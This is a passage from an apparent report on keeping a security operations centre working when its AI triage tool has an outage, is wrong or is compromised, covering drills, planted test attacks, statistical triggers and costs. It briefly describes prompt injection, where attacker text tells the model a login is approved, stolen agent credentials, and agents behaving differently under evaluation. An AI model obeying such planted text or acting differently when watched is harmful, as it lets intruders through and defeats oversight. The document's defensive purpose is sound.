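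An ordinary outage stops the AI's work on every alert, whereas refusals mostly affect alerts that contain attack code, where a SOC least wants to lose the AI's help. The sensible preparation is to give the tool real attack samples from closed cases, record which ones it refuses, and have a model ready on the company's own machines to handle those. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, and a company unwilling to do that needs to choose another in advance.

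### Writing the degraded mode

A degraded mode is a planned way of working, with fewer functions or slower service, while a tool is unavailable. To plan one, the team first has to find everything that depends on the AI. One way is to have an analyst work the finance clerk's case by hand and note each screen, password or search that belongs to the AI product. The invented team's list might look like this.

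| Function | What may stop with the AI | Degraded mode |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the SIEM | Analysts reach it through the AI product | Every analyst has a direct account and has used it this quarter |
| Searching logs | The AI writes the searches, and its connectors hold the access rights | Saved searches for each of the ten alert families, stored outside the AI product |
| Checking addresses | The AI product pays for the look-up service | A separate subscription, or a free public service |
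| Ordering the queue | The AI scores each alert | A fixed ranking based on the detection rule and the account |
| Closing alerts | The AI closes 800 a day | Alerts that nobody has read stay open, marked "unread" |
| Locking accounts | The agent has the permission and the analysts don't | The shift lead can lock accounts directly |

Connectors are the links the AI uses to read other systems, and they are easy to forget because analysts never see them. The team should also check that the logs it needs are still searchable. Yonni Shelmerdine, a product chief at Vega Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that high storage costs can lead companies to freeze or filter out critical logs. If the clerk's mail records are in a slow archive, the analyst can't finish her check in 15 minutes.

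### Who declares an outage, and when

One person on every shift must be able to declare an outage without asking a manager, because a manager may not answer at three in the morning. In the invented team, the shift lead declares an outage if the AI has returned no verdicts for 30 minutes, or if more than a quarter of the past hour's alerts have no verdict. Analysts then start triaging unaided. If that continues for two hours, the shift lead calls in more people.

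With these thresholds, the team would have waited through OpenAI's 13-minute failure, and would have started manual work without calling anyone in during the 78 minutes of Claude errors. Waiting half an hour delays little work, because three analysts could triage only six alerts in that time. In a suspension such as Fable 5's, the provider has already announced that the model is unavailable, so the team should switch to its replacement without waiting.

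The team can't wait for the provider to announce an ordinary outage. SentinelOne's systems failed at 13:37, but the company didn't post a notice on its customer portal until 14:50 or email all customers until 18:27, almost five hours after the failure. It partly blamed the delay on the lack of a status page separate from its production systems. A SOC can send the AI a harmless test alert every five minutes and sound an alarm when no verdict comes back. It should keep its outage plan and phone list somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems the plan covers.

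### One shift without the AI

Three analysts on an eight-hour shift can triage 96 of the 300 alerts at 15 minutes per alert, which leaves 204 waiting. The shift lead can call in three more people, cut each check to five minutes, or rank the alerts and start with the highest-ranked.

The last column of the table assumes that a full check catches 80% of attacks, which is the team's target, and that a five-minute check catches 50%. It also assumes that the 96 highest-ranked alerts contain 70% of the attacks and the top 138 contain 80%.

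| What the shift does | Alerts checked | Alerts waiting | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three analysts, full checks, random order | 96 | 204 | 26% |
| Three more people | 192 | 108 | 51% |
| Five-minute checks | 288 | 12 | 48% |
| Full checks on the highest-ranked alerts | 96 | 204 | 56% |
| Three more people, full checks on the top 138 and quick checks on the rest | 300 | 0 | 74% |

**Calling people in** is the simplest option, but the team can sustain it for the shortest time. If the three extra people arrive two hours into the shift, the team triages 168 alerts instead of 192. Putting six people on every shift takes 18 person-shifts a day, so a team of 15 can't do it for even one full day. The people called in are also the ones due to work the next shift.

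With five-minute checks, analysts read three times as many alerts as with full checks, so they catch more attacks as long as they recognise at least 27% of those they see. However, investigating false alarms can use up much of the time saved. If each flagged alert takes another 30 minutes to investigate, the shift gets through about 180 alerts when analysts wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, but only about 103 when hurried analysts wrongly flag 30%. The team therefore has to decide in advance which flagged alerts can wait.

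The team should also skip the same steps every time. For two logins from distant places, a five-minute check might cover the device, the address and any account changes after the second login, but skip the login history. An analyst who improvises may skip the mail records, which held the only proof of an intruder in an earlier version of the clerk's case.

Ranking alerts more than doubles the share of attacks caught with the same staff time, but only if the ranking is good. If it's no better than chance, the share falls back to 26%. The ranking can't use the AI's scores, so the invented team ranks alerts about accounts that control money or systems first, then alerts from rules that have caught a real attack in the past year, then the rest. The clerk works in finance, so her alert goes to the top. An attacker who knows the order could work through an unimportant account, so analysts should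 also read a small random sample from the bottom group.

The last row combines all three measures, which the team could sustain for one bad shift. I would still rank first and then call people in, because ranking requires nothing extra once somebody has written the rules.

### Recovery and the backlog

The shift lead shouldn't declare the outage over as soon as verdicts start to return. On 30 July 2026, after two and a half hours of trouble, Anthropic announced that it was "back to errors across all models", according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, but IsAIDownNow didn't record normal service for another hour. The invented team waits until its test alerts have come back correctly for an hour before declaring the outage over. Somebody also has to check the connectors. After the September outage, OpenAI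 warned that some people who control Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again.

Missing logs are a less obvious danger. SentinelOne's consoles were back by 20:11, but its systems didn't finish taking in the delayed data until 10:00 the next morning. An agent that searches during such a gap may find nothing because the records haven't arrived. Tsegai and colleagues found that most of their agents dismissed attacks when a search came back empty, so the AI would dismiss real attacks quickly and confidently. The team should confirm that the logs are complete before it lets the AI work through the backlog.

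The AI can clear the backlog after an outage if it can handle several alerts at once. In an outage of 4 hours 24 minutes, 165 alerts arrive and the three analysts fully check about 53, leaving about 112. New alerts keep arriving every 96 seconds, and an agent as fast as CORTEX takes 152 seconds for each, so it has to work on at least two at a time to keep up. At four at a time, it clears the backlog in about two hours. The team should check before an outage whether its contract allows that rate.

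When the AI comes back after an outage, it first reviews the unread alerts in ranked order. It then rechecks the alerts that analysts closed after a quick check, and a second analyst reviews each case where the AI and the first analyst disagree. This finds some of the attacks that hurried analysts missed and gives the team a first estimate of how many a five-minute check misses.

### Running a drill

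In a drill, the team carries out this plan while the AI is still available. Suppose the invented team runs a four-hour drill on a Tuesday afternoon and receives about 160 alerts, ten of which are simulated attacks.

Two weeks before the drill, the organiser picks the shift, prepares the simulated attacks, warns the IT help desk and agrees the conditions for stopping, such as a confirmed real intrusion or an analyst going home sick. As on a manual shift, the AI keeps running in the background, and an off-shift colleague steps in if it flags a real attack.

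The organiser hides the AI's verdicts and summaries at a time the shift doesn't know in advance. Timing starts with the first alert that arrives without them. The shift lead has to notice, declare the outage, say aloud who owns which part of the queue and open the plan. The analysts then work in degraded mode. After three hours the organiser restores the AI, removes it again 20 minutes later to see whether the shift lead ends the outage response too soon, and then restores it for good.

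The results might look like this.

| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | 40 minutes, against a target of 30 | Nobody was watching for the alarm |
| Alerts read | 40 of 160 | Close to the most that three people could do in the time left |
| Attacks found | 4 of 10 | One misjudged, five unread |
| Backlog at the end | 120 | How long the AI will need to catch up |

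The split in the third row is the most useful part. The analysts recognised four of the five attacks they read, so practice in investigating would help them little, but a better ranking or shorter checks might have let them read the other five. Ten attacks are too few for a precise score, because four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. The team should therefore combine results from several drills.

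In the debrief, held the same day if possible, the shift goes through the timeline and lists everything that didn't work, such as a saved search that returned an error or a phone number for someone who has left. Every fault needs an owner and a date for the fix, and the next drill should start with the steps that failed, or the same faults will reappear the following year.

Analysts can also ruin a drill by quietly asking a chatbot on their phones. In *SoK*, a review of AI in essential services such as power and water, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this unapproved use "shadow AI" and list incident analysis among its uses. The temptation will be stronger in a real outage, and analysts may paste confidential logs into a service the company hasn't approved. The outage plan should name an approved substitute.

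### Announced or surprise, test copy or live network

The first drill should be announced, because it will mostly uncover missing passwords, and the team can find those without being surprised. An announced drill can't measure how long people take to notice an outage, since they are expecting it. Once the plan works, the organiser can announce the week but not the hour, and later run a drill with no notice on a night shift. The night drill also tests whether the people on the call-in list answer their phones. During a surprise drill, staff may take drastic action, such as cutting off a server, and people who feel tricked may hide their mistakes in the debrief. The organiser should reveal the drill as soon as anyone is about to do something that's hard to undo.

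Choosing whether to run a drill on a test copy or the live network is difficult. On a copy of the SIEM loaded with stored alerts, the organiser can switch everything off without doing harm, but some logins may work on the copy and not on the real system. A live drill finds these faults but exposes the company to some extra risk while it runs. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators of essential services have to run continuously and get few chances to test, and a SOC that works around the clock is in much the same position.

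Hiding the AI's verdicts on live alerts, as in the Tuesday drill, keeps most of the realism and protection, but it does not test whether anything else breaks when the AI product is gone. To check this, the team can disconnect the product for 15 minutes at a quiet time, with its supplier on the phone, and have each analyst log in and run one search.

### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to "lose manual skills needed for managing systems during AI failures or system outages".

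The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a voltage reading, and writing clear procedures for incidents. They say any process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and their incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also tell buyers to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and to keep control of turning its AI features on and off. A SOC could raise both points with its own supplier.

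The agencies' guidance is all voluntary. They name the loss of skill as a risk but don't say how much manual practice would prevent it, and they don't ask for drills. Their advice on reverting also fits a power plant better than a SOC. A plant's older automation can often run the process by itself, but the hypothetical team has nothing to revert to that could read 900 alerts a day, so it has to plan to do less during an outage.

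### Whether drills improve performance

The outage reports offer some evidence that drills can find faults in a plan. In June 2025, OpenAI's engineers had no emergency tool for quickly reconnecting their servers, which lengthened the outage. SentinelOne had no independent place to post updates. A drill could have exposed either fault before an outage. OpenAI later planned regular recovery drills, but that isn't evidence that drills work.

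Other fields rehearse similar losses. Hospital staff practise going back to paper when the electronic records system is down. Companies hold continuity exercises in which departments act out losing a building or a supplier. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break part of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. A SOC can borrow methods from these fields, such as ready-printed forms and an agreed point for stopping the drill. These practices are common, but that doesn't establish that they improve people's performance. Chaos engineering mainly tests whether software recovers and doesn't measure whether staff remember what to do.

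The best evidence that drills improve people's skills comes from the medical studies that McGaghie and colleagues pooled, but those trainees repeated one procedure many times with feedback. With three analysts on a shift, the invented team needs five drills before everyone has taken part once. At that rate, drills can show whether the plan works and who can't log in, but the analysts will have to build their triage skills through exercises and manual rotation.

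A SOC that wanted better evidence could drill only some shifts, then give every shift a surprise drill six months later and compare their time to declare and the attacks they found. A single team of 15 has too few shifts for a clear answer, but a firm that monitors many companies' networks might have enough.

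## Preparing and drilling for AI that is wrong or compromised

A silent failure is harder to notice than an outage because the AI keeps giving verdicts, so the team first has to work out that something is wrong. If the invented team's AI started closing alerts about real attacks along with the others it closes, it would pass on fewer than 100 alerts a day, and analysts would think they were having a quiet week.

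Analysts notice false alarms quickly because the alerts are sent to them for review, but an attack that the AI wrongly closes isn't. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. Practitioners in the same interviews said they were worrying less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they handed more work to AI.

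### Five causes

Suppose the clerk's Lisbon login really is an intruder. The AI could come to close the alert for several reasons.

| Cause | What happens in the clerk's case | Would planted cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work has changed since the team tested the tool | The company has moved its gateway, and the AI still trusts the old address, which an intruder now rents | Yes, if some of them involve the new gateway |
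| Missing log data | The mail server has stopped sending records, so the AI finds no forwarding rule | Yes, if they leave traces in the mail server's own records |
| Faulty update | The supplier's new model gives too much weight to a passed identity check | Yes, probably within a week or two |
| Hostile instructions | Text that the intruder controls tells the model the login is approved | Rarely, because the planted cases contain no such text |
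| Stolen access | Someone using the tool's own login adds an exception for one address | Only if a planted case uses that address |

Planted cases reveal accidents well but attacks on the tool poorly. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* notes that some companies admit the problem of hidden instructions may never be solved, so a team has to plan for it.

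For attacks, the most useful advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs, and regular audits of changes to an agent's identity and permissions. An intruder who steals an agent's keys acts under a trusted name, so the audit logs look legitimate. The agencies add that degraded or unusual performance can be a sign of compromise, so a team shouldn't assume that a falling score is an accident.

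### Planting known cases in the live queue

The invented team plants three simulated attacks a day, or about 20 a week, and records whether the AI passes each one to an analyst. To measure false alarms, it also plants as many harmless cases that look suspicious. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar safeguard to test AI tools that review scientific papers. The tools read a clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. The errors are subtle, clear or blatant, and are spread thinly so that each copy resembles a typical paper. For a SOC, misses on subtle cases would be an early warning, and a miss on a blatant one would justify an immediate check.

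Making the cases hard enough takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI models. The first versions of the errors were too basic to separate one model from another, and better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Similarly, a SOC could build a case around a missing record, such as a sign-in with no record that anyone entered the usual code.

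The simulated attack should start with a test account that signs in and changes a mail setting. If the organiser instead pastes a finished alert and its records into the queue, the AI will pass the test even when the mail server's real records have stopped arriving. The account also needs an ordinary name, since "test-user-7" would reveal the test, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The list of planted cases should be stored where the AI can't read it.

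The team should keep a second score for the whole process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes one for AI companies that now use their models to review much of their own research. This score is the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose a security team's AI flags 19 of 20 attacks and the analysts wrongly close three of those alerts. The team has then caught 16 attacks, although the tool's own score is 19 out of 20.

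The same proposal also includes metrics for the time from an AI agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. A SOC that recorded these separately could see whether the tool or the queue was causing a delay.

An independent check can catch failures that nobody thought to plant as tests. The team could have a model from another supplier recheck 100 of the 800 alerts the AI closes each day. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that the errors different models caught were surprisingly uncorrelated, though in papers rather than alerts.

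Suppose the two models normally disagree on five of the 100. Fifteen disagreements would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 1,000, and an analyst could read all 15 in under four hours to find out which model was wrong. Reading the AI's own reports is a poor substitute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

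### When the score falls from 19 to 14

Suppose the AI catches 19 of the 20 planted attacks one week and 14 the next. To find out how easily this could happen by chance, assume that nothing has changed, so that the seven misses fell at random among the 40 cases. The chance that six or more of them land in the second week is

(C(20,6) × C(20,1) + C(20,7) × C(20,0)) / C(40,7) = 852,720 / 18,643,560 ≈ 4.6%

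where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. Had the team been looking for a change in either direction, the figure would double to 9.1%. A drop this large is fairly good evidence of a fault, but not conclusive.

The 4.6% is not the probability that the tool is fine, which also depends on how often such tools fail and how many attacks this one usually catches. Suppose that in any given week there is a 2% chance that a fault has cut the detection rate to 70%. If the tool normally catches 95% of planted attacks, a score of 14 makes a fault about 93% likely. If it normally catches 90%, a fault is only about 31% likely, because a working tool at that level scores 14 much more often. One earlier score of 19 is compatible with any true rate from 75% to 99.9%, so the team needs months of scores from before anything goes wrong.

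Testing again is the quickest way to settle the matter. At CORTEX's speed, the AI would get through 40 stored attacks in about an hour and 40 minutes. The team could decide in advance to stop trusting the AI if it catches 33 or fewer. A tool that really catches 95% would fail this test about one time in 300, and one that had dropped to 70% would pass about one time in 42. Stored cases don't test whether fresh logs are arriving, so somebody has to check that separately.

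A score of 14 is too low a trigger for the extra test. The table shows how four possible triggers would perform on 20 planted attacks a week.

| Run the extra test if the AI catches | False alarms with a tool that catches 95% | Chance of noticing, in one week, a tool that has dropped to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 1 week in 3,000 | 58% |
| 15 or fewer | 1 week in 390 | 76% |
| 16 or fewer | 1 week in 63 | 89% |
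| 17 or fewer | 1 week in 13 | 96% |

The invented team picks 16, which would cause less than one unnecessary test a year. The extra test is a small enough burden that 17 would be defensible too.

### Withdrawing trust

Switching off a faulty AI may do more harm than the fault. In the outage example, three analysts working down a ranked queue caught 56% of attacks, so a tool that still catches 70% does better. If the cause looks accidental, the team should first remove the AI's permission to close alerts but keep using its verdicts to sort the queue. The 800 alerts it would have closed then stay open, and the team can check about 188 of them in its 47 spare hours.

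A team that suspects its AI tool is compromised should switch it off. The 30% the tool misses may include everything the intruder does, so its average score no longer means much. Possible signs of compromise include an unexplained change to the tool's settings, a login to its account from an unknown place, and a report that doesn't match the logs. A team that can't tell whether the tool is wrong or compromised should assume a compromise, at least until it has checked for these signs.

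The shift lead may restrict the AI or switch it off without asking anyone, as in an outage. Restoring it requires both the head of the SOC and someone who wasn't responsible for running the tool, because a shift lead with a growing backlog has a strong incentive to turn it back on.

An intruder may control the tool's console, so the team should use the company's own identity system to withdraw the tool's keys and its rights to close alerts, unlock accounts and delete records. The analysts then switch to the degraded mode they have rehearsed for outages. Until they know what happened, they should discuss the problem by phone, because the tool may be able to read their tickets and chat messages.

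Before anyone reinstalls the tool, an engineer should copy its settings, model version, stored instructions, memory and search history to a place the tool can't write to, because reinstalling could destroy the evidence.

Finally, the team has to recheck the alerts the AI has closed since it last passed a test. In a week the AI closes 5,600 alerts, which would take 1,400 hours to triage by hand, or more than 19 days of the whole team's time. On the earlier assumption that one closed alert in 1,000 normally hides an attack, about six of that week's alerts would be missed attacks. If the AI's miss rate had risen from 5% to 30% for the whole week, there would be about 34.

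The team can start with the kind of alert the AI missed most often in the planted cases. Suppose five of the six misses were login attacks, and logins make up a tenth of the closed alerts. Checking those 560 alerts for five minutes each would take about 47 hours, all the team's spare time in a day. A second model can reread the rest and flag the alerts where it disagrees with the first. If the first batch turns up real attacks, the team should go back another week, because the fault may have begun shortly before the test the AI passed.

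### A drill in which the AI is wrong

This drill runs on a copy of the SIEM with stored alerts, so no real intruder benefits. Three off-shift analysts each work through the same 20 alerts with the AI's summaries and verdicts. They can also open a list of 40 alerts that the AI has "closed".

The first eight verdicts are right. Of the next 12, the organiser has rewritten four in the AI's usual style, so that three attacks look harmless and one harmless alert looks like an attack. The closed list contains two more attacks. All these errors occur because the AI has no access to the mail server's records, so analysts who compare notes can work out what is wrong with the tool as well as which verdicts are wrong.

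Opening with correct verdicts copies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy was 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

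The organiser scores over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The three analysts have 12 chances between them to accept a wrong verdict and 48 to reject a right one. If they accept five wrong verdicts and reject nine right ones, telling them to be more sceptical would probably reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

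The organiser also times how long it takes someone to report that the tool is faulty. An analyst who corrects all four tickets without reporting the fault has done well, but the AI would still be closing tickets about real attacks on everyone else's shift. Once someone reports the fault, the shift lead has to say which permissions to cut, what evidence to copy and which closed alerts to recheck.

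### What experience of failure teaches people

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students (one later excluded) on a simulated spacecraft life-support system that developed faults. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and the students could check the raw readings themselves. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. Half of the students also experienced two faults in training for which the aid raised no alarm.

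| In the later test | Only warned | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault the first time the aid stayed silent | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the fault the second time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Experiencing missed alarms taught people to look for faults the aid hadn't reported, but it didn't protect them from a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check any more than others when the aid raised no alarm.

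This suggests that SOC analysts who practise only on wrong verdicts won't start looking through closed alerts, so the drill includes both. The second row of the table shows that students who had only been warned caught up after a single real failure, but in a SOC that first failure might be an actual intrusion.

The evidence on wrong diagnoses is more encouraging when people practise on the same kind of error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar simulation. At the end of the session, 20.4% of those who hadn't seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis followed one, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one at the start. Among students who worked for two hours, those who saw the early failure regained trust after about 20 correct diagnoses but kept checking more thoroughly throughout. Nobody tested whether this lasted for weeks, so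 a SOC has no evidence on how often to repeat the drill.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment. Five of them had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Because opening a record doesn't ensure that an analyst remembers it correctly, she should write down the value she found when she justifies a verdict.

In the 2010 experiment, 20.4% of people followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 74% in the 2008 experiment. The 2010 students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand before they could take part, and that skill may have protected them, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

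Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. A drill with a light workload could therefore make analysts look better than they are.

Recent studies of AI advice show the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%, much smaller losses than Dratsch and colleagues found. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. A warning email after a faulty update will probably not protect a security team either.

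*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions chosen because the AI had low confidence in its answers, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its output adopted the wrong answer more often than not. SOC analysts are in a similar position when a tool escalates the alerts it is unsure about, because its advice is worst on those alerts.

### Distrust, and the ethics of deceiving staff

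Drills like this could make analysts distrust everything the AI produces, and rejecting more advice doesn't necessarily mean judging it better. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right 75% of the time, presented in different ways. One group rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice, while another rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the right advice. The two groups were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of 0.31 and 0.38 respectively.

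Most of the AI's verdicts in the invented team's queue are right, so extra scepticism like this would mostly overturn correct ones, as would reversing verdicts to look independent. A drill has worked if analysts reject more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones, which the organiser can only know by scoring both.

The Berlin results suggest that distrust may not spread very far. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the readings more often while the aid was silent, but they still accepted its diagnoses as readily as before. The training's narrow effect limits both its benefit and the distrust it causes.

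Deceiving staff is harder to justify than testing a tool. An analyst who learns that her manager fed her false information may reasonably wonder what else isn't genuine, and the team depends on people trusting their managers enough to report their own mistakes. Organisers can limit the deception by getting the team's agreement once a year that some exercises will include planted AI errors, without saying which. This needn't spoil the drill. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid might fail, and most of those who received only the warning still missed the first fault.

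I would also require the organiser to reveal every planted error on the same day, use the results for training and not for anyone's appraisal, and never attach false verdicts to live alerts. In the live queue, the team plants only test cases and does not alter the AI's answers to them.

### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make several non-binding recommendations that fit the procedure above. They advise developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return it to known-good behaviour, and they recommend automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. They also advise organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

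They advise rating each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone can undo it. Closing an alert can seem easy to undo because reopening it takes one click, but reopening it doesn't reverse what an intruder did inside the network in the meantime.

Their fail-safe default is that an agent should stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. That is sound advice, though if it sent the invented team 40 more alerts a day, reviewing them would take 10 hours. It doesn't help when a faulty tool is confident. The clerk's intruder gets through in every row of the table of causes, and the AI may not express doubt in any of them.

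The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, before an agent takes them. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact. The agencies also say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An AI that closes 800 security alerts a day, some of them about accounts that control money, does not seem to fit that limit.

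The guidance has only one line on staff skill, "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy". It relies on human reviewers to catch an agent's mistakes but covers neither how those reviewers keep that skill nor practice without AI. It refers readers to the December 2025 principles for operational technology, which do list the loss of manual skills as a risk.

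## Scheduling, paying for and auditing the practices

All these practices take up some of the invented team's 72 analyst-hours a day, or about 26,200 a year, which it also needs for real alerts. The table schedules the practices over one year in a full plan and a reduced plan. In the full plan, the blind sample is 5% and analysts justify their decisions on all 100 alerts the AI passes on each day. The reduced plan cuts the sample to 2%, which still covers the minimum of 90 unaided alerts a quarter. It keeps the sampled reviews, but otherwise analysts have to justify only closures on accounts that control money or systems.

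| Practice | When | Full plan, hours | Reduced plan, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sample | Every day | 3,640 | 1,456 |
| Justifying AI verdicts | Every day | 2,609 | 789 |
| Planting cases to score the AI | Every week | 208 | 208 |
| Unaided test, 25 cases each | January, April, July, October | 375 | 375 |
| Half-day exercise | February, May, August, November | 240 | 240 |
| Outage drill, three people | February, April, June, September, November | 60 | 60 |
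| Drill with a wrong AI, three people | March, May, July, October, December | 60 | 60 |
| Preparing and running the tests, exercises and drills | All year | 356 | 356 |
| Audit | December | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 7,588 (29% of the team's time) | 3,584 (14%) |

The hours for planting, preparation and the audit are guesses. Each test comes a month before an exercise, so the organiser can build the exercise around the weaknesses the test revealed. Every analyst does one drill of each kind over the year.

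The two daily practices take 82% of the full plan's hours, and the rest of the plan takes about 5% of the team's time. A manager who needs hours back should reduce the sample or narrow the justification rule, because cancelling the exercises saves little.

If analysts wrongly flag 10% of the alerts in the sample, investigating those false alarms adds about 730 hours a year. At 36%, the rate among analysts in Bono's study who worked without the agent, it adds about 2,600 hours. Those analysts were judging another company's email, so a team that knows its own network should do better.

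Tests, exercises and the drills in which the AI is wrong happen off shift and take each analyst 45 hours a year, but the rota has almost no room for them. If each analyst works five days a week and loses 40 days a year to leave and sickness, the team can cover 3,300 shifts, and it needs to cover 3,276. The 24 spare shifts provide 192 hours, but the team needs 675 for the off-shift practices. Unless the company pays for overtime or hires someone part-time, the organiser will cancel the exercises when the first person falls ill.

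*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a mid-level analyst in the US costs an employer $78 an hour, including benefits and taxes. At that rate, the full plan costs about $592,000 a year and the reduced plan about $280,000.

Whether the AI still pays for itself once the team pays for the practices depends on how much it does alone. Casoria and colleagues simulated the economics of language models in SOCs and found most set-ups unprofitable. An accurate model that only assisted analysts could pay for itself if adoption cost up to about 10% of the cost of doing the work by hand. For one that worked alone, the limit was 80 to 90%. The invented team would need 81,900 hours a year to triage all its alerts by hand, and the full plan takes about 9% of that. That share would use up nearly all the savings from an AI that only assists, but a team whose AI closes most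 alerts can afford it.

The simulation treats training as a one-off cost and leaves out the cost of regular practice. It also assumes that analysts detect and redo every wrong answer, which they can do only if they keep the skills that practice is meant to protect.

### If the team can afford only one or two practices

An outage drill should come first. It takes about 22 hours, including preparation, and shows whether analysts can log in and search without the AI, which they need to do before they can triage alerts. To run the drill, the team also has to write its rules for ranking alerts, which would help in an outage even if the team never practised again.

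The 2% blind sample should come second, with one planted attack per shift. It gives analysts regular unaided work, keeps them up to date with the network and produces a score. The evidence that it preserves skill is indirect because it comes mainly from pilots, whose recent flying predicted how well they flew.

A team of mostly juniors should put exercises ahead of the sample, because people who never learned to triage need teaching before practice. The full justification rule should come last, because it takes more than ten times as long as the exercises themselves and nobody has shown that it preserves skill.

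### What working unaided costs

Security teams usually work more slowly and less accurately without AI, though much of the evidence comes from companies that sell it. For its benchmark *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to two groups in July and August 2025. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about public access to a cloud storage folder and one about failed logins. One group used an AI agent from Dropzone AI, and the other used ordinary Amazon and Microsoft security tools.

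The AI group finished 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the logins. If that means 45% and 61% less time, investigating by hand takes 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

Published accuracy figures conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives 97% with the AI and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the logins. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for the AI group but 86% and 81% for the people working by hand. The Alliance's figures are probably correct, because they fit its headline claim that AI users were 22 to 29% more accurate. If Virtualization Review is right, people working by hand were only 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate.

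Dropzone AI, whose product the study tested, supported the project and announced the results jointly with the Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance (2025) maintains that the company had no influence on the content. The study's design also has weaknesses. People working by hand covered 29% less of a seven-point checklist on the second alert than on the first, compared with a 16% drop for the AI group. The Alliance attributes this to fatigue, but the second alert may have been harder, and two alerts are much less work than a full shift. The Alliance's summaries also include no results for cases where the AI was wrong.

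Bono's trial at Microsoft is more informative because it separates the ways the agent helped. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes about 83% of that gain to the agent clearing harmless emails from the queue, and 17% to analysts seeing its verdicts and reasons. When analysts had to read every email, those who saw the verdicts finished the queue 11% faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Hiding the verdict on an alert an analyst would read anyway may therefore add little time. Most of the extra time that unaided practice takes comes from reading alerts the AI would have closed.

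Other trials found smaller gains. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a Microsoft trial of 149 novice analysts, in which those with an AI assistant were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the trial was neither blinded nor peer-reviewed. Casoria and colleagues cite a security trial in which experts were about 26% slower with AI on one response task.

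None of these trials followed analysts who relied on an AI for a year and then lost it. Such analysts might be slower than the trial participants who worked by hand.

### A team of three

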